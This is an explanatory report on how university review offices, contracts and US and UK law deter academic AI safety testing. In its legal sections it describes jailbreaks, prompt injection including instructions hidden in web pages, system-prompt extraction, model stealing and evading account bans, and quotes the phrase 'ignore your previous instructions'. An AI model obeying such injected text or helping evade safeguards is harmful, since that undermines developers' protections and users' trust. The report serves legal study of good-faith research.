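# How legal caution at universities affects which AI safety studies academics attempt

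## How a university decides whether a study may go ahead

AI safety research includes testing AI systems for flaws, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous instructions when a user words the request cleverly, or an image generator whose training data contains illegal images. Developers do much of this testing themselves. Academics also do it, often without the developer's permission, and can break a product's contract, come close to violating anti-hacking law, or handle legally restricted data. Legal scholars use the term "chilling effect" for when people give up lawful and useful activity because they fear legal or other reprisal. The size of that effect in academic AI research depends partly on the law and partly on universities, whose committees, contract rules and lawyers can keep an idea from becoming a published study.

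### Four kinds of research

Jailbreak testing is the most familiar kind. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. A tester might take a request that a chatbot refuses, rewrite it as a scene in a novel, and record how often the chatbot then complies. Testing a commercial model requires an account, and anyone who opens one accepts the company's terms of service, a contract that lists forbidden uses. The company can close the account if it objects to the test.

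Model extraction means recovering hidden properties of a model, such as its size or parameters, from its answers to queries. A researcher might send many thousands of queries through the API (the interface programs use to query a company's model) and calculate the model's dimensions from the numbers returned. The legal difficulty is that the contract may forbid queries made for this purpose, even if each one looks like an ordinary customer's.

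Other researchers evaluate models or algorithms already in public use. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, describe a planned test of commercial age-verification software in which participants would wear simple disguises and present various ID cards. Such software is a technical barrier meant to keep people out. The team designed the study to avoid "unauthorized access", the core of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking statute. They found that fraud law was the harder problem, because the test required false data.

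A data audit examines what a training dataset contains. An auditor might download a public collection of web images and search it for medical photographs, or for sexual images of children. The auditor may not need an account, but if the search finds such images, the auditor is holding personal data or, in the second case, material that is a crime to possess.

One project can raise several of these problems at once. *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research* (Park and Albert, 2024) separately covers the CFAA, copyright, contract law and Section 1201, the part of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

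### From the researcher to the conference

No single office at a typical US university clears a study's legal risk. Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2024) observe in *Web Scraping for Research*, a guide to collecting web data automatically, that the relevant offices do not usually work together and that researchers must often navigate them on their own.

The researcher makes the first decision, and can drop an idea before anyone else hears of it. According to Xiao and colleagues, many academics do not consider legal risk, or assume that the ethics board handles it. Among those who do consider it, some have more to lose than others, since a graduate student might lose a visa over a dispute that a tenured professor can survive.

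A student also needs a willing supervisor, who may have to answer for the student's conduct. At Carnegie Mellon University, faculty members who sponsor student subscriptions to ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's chatbot for universities, are responsible for compliance with the user agreement. A supervisor in that position has a personal reason to suggest a safer topic, and any such suggestion will probably be made in conversation and go unrecorded.

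The next reviewer is the ethics board, which in the United States is called the institutional review board (IRB). It must approve research on human subjects and can stop any study within its remit. The board is responsible for the welfare of the people studied, not for legal exposure. Brown and colleagues note that IRBs generally lack the expertise to judge the legal implications of scraping and will not consider them. IRB approval therefore does not show that a study is legally safe, and a jailbreak test without human participants may never come before the board.

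The contracts office is a less obvious source of approval, but it may matter more for AI testing. Under the University of Louisville's *University Contract Review and Approval and Signature Authority* (2024), online click-through terms count as contracts, and the university's lawyers must review contracts made in its name. An employee who clicks "I agree" on the university's behalf without authority may be personally liable and may face discipline, up to dismissal. UT Austin similarly warns its staff about personal responsibility for the terms of AI tools. Penn State's *Electronic Click-Through Contracts* lists the online terms that employees may accept, and they must submit a request for any others. Such a list can accommodate research. For example, Penn State has cleared its staff to accept the terms of off-the-shelf fitness trackers for studies, provided the devices stay in the country.

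It is harder to know how often these rules have an effect. *Effective Acquisition and Appropriate Use of Internet-based Services and Software* (Roeth, Allison and colleagues, 2013), a working-group report for the University of California, estimated that click-through services had tens of thousands of uses across the system, and found that most people who clicked had no authority to bind the university. The group also thought it unclear when an employee clicks as an individual, and listed acceptable-use policies among the terms that might affect academic freedom. Louisville's policy still exempts agreements that people make in an individual capacity. A professor who uses a personal account and credit card may therefore bypass the contracts office, but the drawback becomes clear only if the company sues.

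A campus licence for an AI product closes some of that gap and adds a restriction. UC Davis' *UC Terms of Use for OpenAI Services* forbids users to "engage in model extraction or stealing attacks" and requires them to follow OpenAI's usage policies. Under the *Drexel ChatGPT Edu Terms of Use*, violations can lead to disciplinary action. A researcher on such a campus who breaks the vendor's rules also breaks the employer's, and the university could act even if the vendor never complained.

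### Whose lawyer the general counsel is

General counsel are the lawyers who advise a university, and their client is the university itself, as the University of Rochester tells its staff. Richards and Krohn (2024) told a training session for college lawyers that most general counsels would describe themselves as lawyer to the institution, the board and management. At UC Santa Cruz, campus counsel also represent employees, but only for acts within the scope of their jobs. Speaking frankly to counsel can be risky, because under UT Austin's *Attorney-Client Privilege*, a university attorney who learns of conduct harmful to the university must disclose it to management.

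Counsel has more power to stop some studies than others. If a study needs a contract in the university's name, counsel's refusal can be final. For other studies, Brown and colleagues point out, researchers may consult counsel but typically do not have to, and the answer they get is advice. Few junior academics would want to ignore that advice, however.

A case at MIT shows the limits of what a university's lawyers can do for students. In 2014, a student named Rubin was fighting a New Jersey subpoena over Tidbit, a student software project. The Tech (2014), the campus newspaper, reported that MIT's lawyers said they could not represent Rubin in court, and that one of them suggested the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, which took the case for free. MIT's president, L. Rafael Reif, then explained in *Response to open letter regarding Tidbit* (The Tech, 2014) that the general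 counsel's office "by definition" could not give students independent advice. He added that academic leaders, not the lawyers, decide whether such a case is the university's business, and that they had decided this one was. Since 2015, MIT and Boston University have run law clinics for their students, but most students elsewhere have nothing comparable.

*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) summarises interviews with researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers' experiences with institutional lawyers were on balance more negative than positive. Some had strong support, including protection in litigation, while others felt the lawyers had undermined them.

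The journal or conference decides last. Most computer security venues ask for an ethics analysis where one is relevant, according to Xiao and colleagues, and reviewers can reject a finished paper on ethical grounds. Reviewers are responsible for upholding the venue's standards and have no duty to defend the author legally. *Above the Parapets*, a post on the blog of the researcher-protection project disclose.io, relays a recommendation that conferences separate law from ethics and stop enforcing any country's law. Rejection comes too late to prevent a study, but an author who expects it may choose a different design at the start.

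### Whether the university will pay

A researcher who is sued will want to know whether the university will provide a lawyer and indemnify them, meaning pay the costs and any judgment. Published policies often begin with broad commitments. The University of Minnesota's *Legal Defense and Indemnification of Employees* (2024) commits the university to defending employees against civil and criminal actions, even groundless ones, and to paying fees, fines and settlements. Columbia University's *Indemnification for Faculty Members* promises cover to the fullest extent the law allows.

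The conditions on indemnification matter more for legally risky research. At Minnesota the employee must have acted in good faith, within the scope of the job and, in a criminal case, with no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. The president decides who qualifies. At Columbia the general counsel rules on doubtful claims, the provost reviews them and the president makes the final decision, though a professor may still go to court. Syracuse University's *3.53 Faculty Indemnification Policy* lets the university decide "in its sole discretion" whether its conditions are met. The University of Vermont defines good faith to include a reasonable belief that the conduct was lawful, and may choose whether to cover criminal charges. Seton Hall University picks the lawyer, controls the case and must approve any settlement.

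Students are less well protected. Minnesota covers employees, including paid research assistants, and approved volunteers, but its definition does not mention students as such. Michigan State University's *Faculty Handbook* does include students, but the university can revoke its cover, and anyone who chooses their own lawyer loses it.

These few policies may not represent the whole sector, but they suggest two legal risks for researchers. A researcher who asks counsel about a study, hears that it may be unlawful and runs it anyway will struggle to claim a reasonable belief that it was lawful. Using a personal account lets a professor bypass the contracts office, but it also lets the university argue that the professor acted as an individual, outside the scope of the job. Researchers cannot know how either question would be decided before they are sued.

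Defending against even a weak legal claim can be expensive. In behavioural science, three academics who write the blog Data Colada reported evidence of fabricated data in four papers by the Harvard professor Francesca Gino, who sued them and Harvard for $25 million. A fundraising appeal that Brunet reposted put the cost of the bloggers' defence at between $50,000 and $600,000, and their employers had at that point agreed to pay only part of it. According to Poets&Quants' *Francesca Gino Wins a Round in Her Continuing Courtroom Drama* (2025), the judge considered the defamation claims weak but declined to make Gino cover the bloggers' legal bills.

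### What a refusal costs the office

In this invented example, each AI-testing project has a 0.5% chance of leading to a legal dispute, and a dispute costs $300,000 to defend. The expected cost is 0.005 × $300,000, or $1,500 per project. An office that approves 200 such projects a year would face an average of one dispute a year. If the disputes are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

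Suppose also that each study is worth $10,000 to the university in grants and reputation. Approving all 200 brings in $2 million at an expected cost of $300,000, so the university as a whole should approve them. But the office weighs the decision differently, because the dispute will have a known date and cost and can be traced to whoever approved the project, while the office doesn't see what is lost when it refuses one.

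This incentive would lead an office to refuse a study, or demand a safer design, even when the study is worth its risk. The office would also become stricter after a dispute, whether or not the odds had changed, and would delay freely, since waiting hurts the researcher. Researchers who foresee this may not ask. In interviews that Pisaniello and colleagues describe, some participants worried that lawyers would slow things down or "just say no", though most regarded lawyers as an important resource.

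The predicted effect should be clearest where a study needs a contract, because an office that nobody has to consult cannot refuse much. The stakes may also be lower than the example implies. Xiao and colleagues note that a website can typically recover little or nothing in damages from a researcher who broke its terms but did it no serious harm, which leaves mainly the cost of defence. They argue that lawyers should manage risk instead of trying to remove it, and may properly advise a client that a breach of contract is worth its consequences.

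Several things could make a university more willing to approve a study. The *1940 Statement of Principles* from the AAUP, the main US association of professors, says teachers are entitled to full freedom in research and publication. A professor can cite it against a veto, but it does not cover legal bills. Prestige may count for more, because a president who wants a reputation for bold research can overrule a cautious office, much as MIT's leaders chose to back the Tidbit students. Insurance shifts part of the cost to an insurer. The AAUP's *Academic Freedom Field Guide* directs members to professional liability insurance sold through an affiliated union, and Seton Hall may require staff to use up certain other cover before the university pays.

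### Studies that leave no record

Studies that were never attempted leave no record, which limits all evidence on this subject. A contracts office may keep the email in which it refused a request, but a doctoral student who quietly picks a safer topic leaves nothing to count. For the interviews above, Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, spoke with 36 researchers about 130 projects and incidents. They chose people who had experience of legal risk, so their sample would not include an academic who stayed away from the field altogether. Counting published papers does not help much by itself, since nobody knows how many there would have been without legal caution.

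What evidence can reveal is the fate of studies that at least reached the stage of a plan. Four outcomes are worth keeping apart.

| Outcome | Example | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | The team drops a jailbreak study, or finishes it and never publishes | Testimony, sometimes an office file |
| Delayed | The study waits months for a contract review | Dates on applications and drafts |
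| Moved to another target | The team tests an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, in place of a commercial one | A published paper, which may not mention the switch |
| Carried out anyway | The team breaks the terms and publishes | A published paper |

A delay may do little harm. Moving the study to another target can do much more harm, because it can leave the product that people actually use unexamined, even if the science is good.

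Even when a change of plan is documented, its cause may not be legal. Cost and lack of access are other possible explanations, and they often occur together. Brown and colleagues report that Twitter ended free research access in 2023 and charged roughly $500,000 a year for comparable data, and that Meta shut down CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts, in 2024. An academic who gave up a Twitter study in 2023 may have feared a lawsuit or been unable to afford the data. Others may lack the skills, as social scientists have not always kept up with current methods of collecting and protecting data. Publication incentives can also favour an open-weight model, because other researchers can rerun the test on the same parameters, whereas a company can change its product at any time.

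These explanations sometimes overlap with the legal one. Brown and colleagues expect researchers who lose official access to turn to scraping, which carries more legal risk, so a price rise can end up raising a legal question for the university's general counsel.

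## What anti-hacking law forbids and where it is unclear

A lawyer advising on such a study in the United States has to consider the CFAA early, because on some readings violating a website's rules is a federal crime. Congress passed the statute in 1984 as a narrow law against breaking into computers. Later amendments and court decisions widened it, and lawyers still disagree about its scope.

### Access, damage and loss

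The provision that matters most to researchers applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a "protected" computer "without authorization", or who "exceeds authorized access", and so obtains information from it. Courts treat any computer connected to the internet as protected. A person who logs in with a stolen password has no authorization. Someone with permission to use a system exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from a part of it that is closed to them. Paying customers of a chatbot already have some access, so a prosecutor would usually have to show that they exceeded it.

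A separate provision forbids knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally damaging a protected computer. Damage means harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. In *Pulte Homes*, a case about a union that flooded a company with calls and emails, an appeals court found damage because the company could no longer send and receive messages properly. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 legal analysis of attacks on chatbots by Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, says that courts generally find no damage where someone has only read or copied confidential information.

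The government can prosecute violations, and the injured company can sue. A first offence of obtaining information is ordinarily a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial gain or to further another crime. A company that sues must usually show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, which can include the cost of responding to the incident, assessing the damage and restoring the system.

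A hypothetical company notices a burst of odd queries, and three engineers each spend 12 hours investigating them at $150 an hour. The investigation costs $5,400, which is over the loss threshold. But the Supreme Court has indicated that the loss must come from technological harm, such as corrupted files, so a court might not count the cost of an investigation that found no such harm.

Good motives do not excuse unauthorized access. Albert and colleagues explain that courts ask whether the access was the person's conscious objective, so a researcher who breaks in to expose a flaw still meets that test.

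### What the rulings settled

Until 2021, what the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibited depended on where a researcher could be sued. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) counted four federal appeals courts that read the law's phrase "exceeds authorized access" broadly and three that read it narrowly. Under the broad reading, which applied in Massachusetts and Texas, using a system for a purpose its terms forbade could violate the CFAA. New York and California were under the narrow reading, which required the person to get past a technical barrier.

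*Sandvig v. Barr* (earlier *Sandvig v. Sessions*) arose from a plan by two university researchers, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, to test employment websites for discrimination. The tests required creating fake accounts and supplying false information, both of which the sites' terms prohibited. According to the opinion, they joined two other researchers and a journalism nonprofit in June 2016 to challenge the CFAA's information provision before anyone had enforced it against them. In 2020 a federal trial court in Washington held that the planned research would not be a crime under the CFAA, so it did not decide whether the provision was constitutional. The ruling took almost four years to get, does not bind other courts, and left the websites free to sue for breach of contract.

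The Supreme Court took up the same provision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer had taken information from a database he was allowed to use, intending to sell it. The Court ruled 6–3 for the officer. Under its "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either may or may not enter a given area of a computer, and someone who may enter does not violate the CFAA by doing so for a bad reason. The ruling removed most of the danger in the broad reading. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that, after the decision, a public website user's breach of the terms of service cannot by itself support a CFAA claim.

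That may be too confident. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a gate must be technical, such as a login, or can also be a contract or policy. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* likewise says the Court did not fully resolve the split between the appeals courts.

*hiQ v. LinkedIn* arose after hiQ, a data company, scraped profiles that LinkedIn members had made public and LinkedIn told it to stop. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, upheld a preliminary order in hiQ's favour. It reasoned that the CFAA's ban on access "without authorization" probably does not apply to pages open to everyone. But the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment against it. Scraping that is probably lawful under the CFAA can therefore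 still lead to a costly contract claim.

In May 2022, the Justice Department issued a charging policy that directs federal attorneys to decline prosecution if the evidence shows that the defendant carried out, and intended, good-faith security research (*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, 2023). Ferber, McClelland and colleagues note in *DOJ's New CFAA Policy* that the researcher must access the computer solely for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of security flaws. The policy also requires the work to be designed to avoid harm.

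The policy helps some AI testers more than others, because a study of whether a chatbot leaks other users' data looks like security research, while a study of whether it gives worse career advice to women may not. Companies can still sue, and state prosecutors can still bring charges under state law. Albert and colleagues add that the department could change the policy "tomorrow".

### Amazon v. Perplexity

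The most important recent case is about Comet, a browser sold by the AI company Perplexity. Its assistant can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things on the user's instructions. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not authorized to use the store. Perplexity declined to have the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026).

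Amazon won the first ruling on 9 March 2026, when Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's systems and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data they had obtained. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Power Ventures*, a Ninth Circuit decision about a company that kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. In her view, it did not matter that Amazon's customers had given the agents permission.

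The Ninth Circuit vacated that order on 4 August 2026 and sent the case back. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win its CFAA claim because the user accesses Amazon with the help of Perplexity's tool, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* puts it. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, had earlier called the trial court's decision "a shockingly poor effort". The law firm ZwillGen notes that the Ninth Circuit did not rule on whether Perplexity had authorization or whether Amazon had shown a $5,000 loss, and that the dispute is still at a preliminary stage.

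The ruling may matter most to academics whose studies give volunteers a tool, such as a browser extension that records what a website shows them. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the volunteers, rather than the researchers, might be the ones who access the site. The ruling does little for a researcher who queries a chatbot from a laboratory account, because that researcher is clearly the chatbot's user.

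State law can also go further than the CFAA. California's statute is very similar to the CFAA, but NYU's *Virginia Supreme Court Expands Computer Crime Law* cites a Virginia decision, *Commonwealth v. Wallace*, as evidence that broadly worded state laws remain a danger to people who test systems in good faith.

### Prompting a model to break its rules

Siva Kumar and colleagues applied the CFAA to eight kinds of attack on machine learning, more than earlier analyses had covered. Their hypothetical tester was a legitimate customer of a paid image-recognition service with terms based on Google's. They reached the following conclusions under both readings of the access provision and under the damage provision.

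| Attack | What the tester does | Illegal access (narrow reading) | Illegal access (broad reading) | Illegal damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters an input to get a chosen answer | No | No | No |
| Model stealing | Rebuilds the model from its answers | No | Possible | No |
| Model inversion | Recovers hidden features of the training data | No | Possible | No |
| Membership inference | Works out whether a record was in the training data | No | Possible | No |
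| Reprogramming | Makes the system do a task it was not built for | No | Yes | Yes |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the data the system learns from | No | Possible | Yes |
| Supply-chain attack | Tampers with a model as others download it | Yes | Yes | Possible |
| Software exploit | Attacks ordinary bugs in the underlying code | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research" predicted that the Supreme Court would read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly, and *Van Buren* largely proved it right. A jailbreak resembles an evasion attack, since the tester only words an input to get a chosen answer. By that comparison, jailbreaking should be legally safe under the narrow reading.

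Three of the same lawyers and researchers were less confident in 2024. Albert and colleagues examined prompt injection, in which carefully written text makes a language model ignore its instructions. They concluded that there is a reasonable argument that such attacks violate the CFAA, even when the tester acts in good faith, though it might not succeed. Their view changed partly because the 2020 analysis concerned a classifier tricked into giving a wrong label, whereas a chatbot has filters, hidden instructions and training data that its developer means to keep from users.

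The uncertainty comes from the word "area". Under *Van Buren*, a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from areas of a computer that are off limits, such as files, folders and databases. A language model has no obvious folders, so it is unclear whether the box where a customer types and the model behind it are separate areas or a single area that the customer has paid to use.

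Albert and colleagues find support in the opinion for both views. Some passages suggest that a person must enter the closed area to violate the CFAA. A tester who types into the ordinary text box does not enter it, much like a thief who stands outside a door and talks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages suggest that obtaining off-limits information by any means is enough. On that view, a prompt that makes a model repeat private training data could violate the CFAA, and a prompt that gets past a simple safety filter perhaps could too.

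*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* starts from the general rule that people do not violate the CFAA by misusing a site they may lawfully access. That rule seems to protect someone testing jailbreaks, but the paper also notes an argument that the tester might be liable in some situations where the developer has added technical safeguards, such as training the model to refuse. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, warns that some forms of prompt injection may violate federal law. Albert and colleagues consider Kilovaty's work an important contribution but say it does not analyse what an "area" of a language model is.

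The legal risk probably depends on what the tester obtains. A prompt that extracts a hidden instruction or a private record obtains information already stored in the system. When a chatbot writes new bomb-making instructions, it is harder to say which restricted part of the system they came from. The typical academic jailbreak study elicits new text of this kind, so it seems legally safer than one that extracts stored information.

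A damage claim over a jailbreak that only produces text would probably fail, because reading information does not impair a system. The legal risk increases if the attack affects other people, for example by corrupting a shared memory or making the service unavailable. Albert and colleagues also consider indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that someone else's AI reads. In that case the unwitting user is the one who accesses the system, which weakens the case against the attacker. The Ninth Circuit paid attention to who "accesses" a site in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which could strengthen the attacker's defence.

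A defendant could also invoke the First Amendment, since an instruction such as "ignore your previous instructions" is plain English. The nearest precedent Albert and colleagues found is *MBTA v. Anderson*, in which Boston's transit authority tried to use the damage provision against MIT students over a conference talk on fare-card flaws. At a 2008 hearing, the judge doubted that the provision covered a talk to an audience, but the case settled without a full opinion.

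A prompt that contains false statements could raise a question under fraud law even if the CFAA does not apply. Xiao and colleagues cite the "Grandma jailbreak", in which a user tells the chatbot an invented family story, as an example of guardrail testing that may involve false information.

### Querying for extraction

Siva Kumar and colleagues cite extraction research that copied commercial neural networks, including ones hosted by Microsoft, IBM and Google, with accuracy above 80% for less than $3. They saw no CFAA violation on the narrow reading, because the tester sends ordinary queries and draws inferences from the answers. On the broad reading, a court might have treated the inferences as forbidden reverse engineering, but *Van Buren* makes that argument much weaker.

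Two risks remain. First, if a court accepts that obtaining off-limits information is enough for a violation, a company could argue that its model's parameters are off limits. It would then have to explain why, given that anyone could calculate them from the model's answers. Second, a team that sends so many queries that other customers' requests fail may have impaired the system's availability, as the union did in *Pulte Homes*. But the damage provision requires intent, so a team that spaces out its queries and stops when the service slows down has a good defence. On the whole, the contract looks like the bigger legal problem for extraction research.

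### Returning after a ban, and scraping

Opening a new account after a ban is probably the riskiest of these acts under the CFAA. Before the ban, a jailbreak tester can argue that the company allowed them access. Afterwards, the company can argue that it withdrew that access and that the tester got back in by hiding their identity. Albert and colleagues consider liability clear where a person has no authorization at all, and *Power Ventures* supports the view that a company can withdraw permission it once gave. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity does not change this, because the court did not reach the question of authorization.

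The tester's best defense is that anyone can sign up for the service, so creating a new account doesn't bypass any access barrier. *Sandvig* helps a little because the court found that a plan involving fake accounts would not be a crime, but the websites in that case had not already banned the researchers. A person who signs up with a different name, phone number and card may also be liable under fraud law.

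The legal risk of scraping a page depends on whether it requires a login. For pages that anyone can see, *hiQ* gives researchers a strong argument in the Ninth Circuit. In 2024, a California trial court extended *hiQ* in *L'Occitane v. Zimmerman Reed*, holding that a company could not withdraw access to its public website by letter alone when it had put up no technical barrier (ZwillGen, *Federal Court Rules Cease-and-Desist Letter Insufficient to Revoke Authorization for CFAA Claim*, 2024). A researcher who scrapes pages behind a password is closer to the situation in *Power Ventures*, as is one who collects chatbot answers through an account or scrapes a social network while logged in.

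### The UK Computer Misuse Act

The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also centres on unauthorised access, but it creates only criminal offences, so a company cannot use it to sue for damages. A person commits the basic offence by making a computer perform a function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The prosecution does not have to prove that the person caused a loss or obtained anything. The Act as passed contains no defence for good-faith research.

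In *DPP v Bignell* (1997), a case much like *Van Buren*, an English court held that police officers committed no offence by using a police database for private purposes. The House of Lords criticised that reasoning in *Allison* (2000) and held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. For a jailbreak tester, the question would be whether the company's consent to ordinary use covers what a jailbreak prompt elicits. This is close to the "area" problem in American law.

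### The request for a Section 1201 exemption

Section 1201's ban on bypassing technical locks covers software, and a person can violate it without making any unlawful copy. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress may adopt temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research. For the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI models to study bias.

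*Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's recommendation published by the U.S. Copyright Office, describes how the request grew. HackerOne, which connects organisations with outside security testers, joined two advocacy groups, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy, in asking for an exemption that also covered other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery and copyright infringement. A group of academics supported them and proposed the term "trustworthiness" research. The academics feared that the security exemption would not cover tests for discrimination, because discrimination is not obviously a security flaw.

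The request had support within the government. In April 2024 John Lynch, the head of the Justice Department's computer crime section, wrote to the Office stressing the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI systems, and Senator Mark Warner sent a similar letter in May. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which published the Hacking Policy Council's account of the proceeding, says the letters called for specific legal protections.

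Copyright owners and technology groups objected to the exemption. The licensing bodies for DVD and Blu-ray encryption feared that it would cover disc players with AI features and weaken protection against piracy. ACT, an association of app developers, called the exemption a threat to "all software markets". A coalition of creators and copyright owners argued that the petitioners had not identified any lock they needed to break. Its lawyer, Steven Englund, told the hearing that if fear of breaking terms of service was stopping projects, an exemption would not help, because the Office could not excuse a breach of contract.

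The Register largely agreed with that last point. She found the research valuable and likely to be non-infringing, but recommended refusal because an exemption would not prevent the harms the researchers described. A company that dislikes a study can close the researcher's account whether or not Section 1201 applies. The Librarian adopted the recommendation on 28 October 2024. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office told reporters that the refusal was not a judgment on the research. She said the research was "simply not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

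To reach that result, the Register considered whether getting past each barrier counts as circumvention, meaning breaking a digital lock. A login does control access, but a researcher who opens a new account after a ban uses valid credentials, and most trial courts have held that this is not circumvention. The Register added that she was not approving the conduct. A rate limit, which caps how many queries a user may send in a given time, only makes the user wait, and OpenAI's documentation explains how to space out queries to avoid errors.

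The Register found that safety filters and safety training are not locks either. A lock under the statute requires a key, such as a password, but a nearly infinite variety of prompts will pass a chatbot's filters. The Register also saw no evidence that a system processes a jailbreak prompt differently from any other. These findings concern copyright law, but a CFAA defendant could use them to argue that a filter is not a gate.

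### Why some petitioners called it a partial win

The refusal gave researchers much of the legal clarity they wanted. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the Office's view that using jailbreak prompts, creating new accounts after a ban and bypassing rate limits do not by themselves violate Section 1201. A researcher threatened under that law can now quote the Office in reply. HackerOne titled its account of the decision *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*.

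The win was partial because a court may disagree with the Office, whereas an exemption would have had the force of law. Breaking encryption to study an AI system for reasons other than security probably remains illegal. The decision also did not affect the CFAA or contracts.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the Copyright Office in these proceedings, read the statute differently. It agreed with the Office about accounts and rate limits, but thought that using a jailbreak to obtain a model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives it, would be circumvention, so it supported the exemption. As a fallback, the NTIA asked the Office to read the existing security research exemption as covering some trustworthiness research, arguing that a biased output is itself a flaw. The Register declined, partly because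 that exemption requires a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission, and researchers testing a company's online chatbot typically have neither.

### The 2027 cycle

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Office issued its notice of proposed rulemaking for the next round on 28 October 2026 and grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. First comments are due on 7 December 2026, opposition comments on 22 February 2027 and replies on 22 March. The Office's overview names only the class on repair and does not indicate whether any of the others concerns AI research.

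Security researchers will probably keep their existing exemption. It appears among the U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions*, and the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for medical device repair, which drew serious opposition. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The last request for an AI research exemption failed over whether Section 1201 is what stops the work, and any new request would face the same question.

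### From legal exposure to behaviour

Legal analysis can establish how much legal risk a study carries, but whether that risk changed anyone's plans is a factual question. In 2024, two agencies reached different conclusions on that question from the same record. The NTIA accepted academics' statements that Section 1201 had a chilling effect separate from their fear of losing their accounts. It also reasoned that a law with heavier penalties than a breach of contract can add to the deterrence. The Register found the statements vague, since nobody had named a project they gave up because of Section 1201.

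The best-documented example before the Office was *Masterkey*, a study of automated jailbreaking. It left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions. It did not report any trouble testing chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. The Register accepted that suspensions had limited the work, but the researchers never wrote that they had considered evading the suspensions or that the law had deterred them. Interpreting the CFAA cannot settle either point, because researchers who misunderstand the statute may avoid a lawful test, and the many academics who, according to Xiao and colleagues, do not think about legal risk may run a legally risky one without hesitation.

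## What AI companies' terms of service forbid

A company's terms of service bind researchers from the day they open an account, whatever courts later decide about the CFAA. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had online terms. The overwhelming majority let the provider, but not the user, change the terms at any time. A study that complies with the terms when a student plans it may therefore breach them by the time the student runs it.

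The rules can also be hard to find. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. Google had one contract for the Gemini API, another for its APIs in general and a separate policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, which made it difficult to know which rules applied. OpenAI also has several sets of terms, and its *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, prevail over a customer's main agreement where the two conflict. A university that negotiates permission for red teaming (testing a system as an adversary would) into its main agreement would need to check that the service terms do not override it.

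### The clauses compared

Companies revise their terms on different schedules. OpenAI's terms for individual users took effect on 1 January 2026, and ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to such terms, found the same text on 5 and 21 October. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on 8 October 2025. In the table below, the older wording for OpenAI, Google and Meta comes from *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, and the research exceptions come from *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). The companies may have changed the wording and the exceptions since.

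| Clause | Wording, by company and date | Research it affects most |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing safeguards | Anthropic (2025) forbids bypassing its "protective measures". Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 (2024) forbids intentionally circumventing safety measures. OpenAI, Google and xAI (2025) forbid platform abuse, a category that often includes breaching guardrails. | Jailbreak testing |
| Reverse engineering and extraction | Google's Gemini API terms (2025) forbid extracting any component, including underlying data and parameter weights. Anthropic (2025) forbids reverse engineering, except where the law does not allow such a ban. | Model extraction, and data audits that try to draw training data out of a model |
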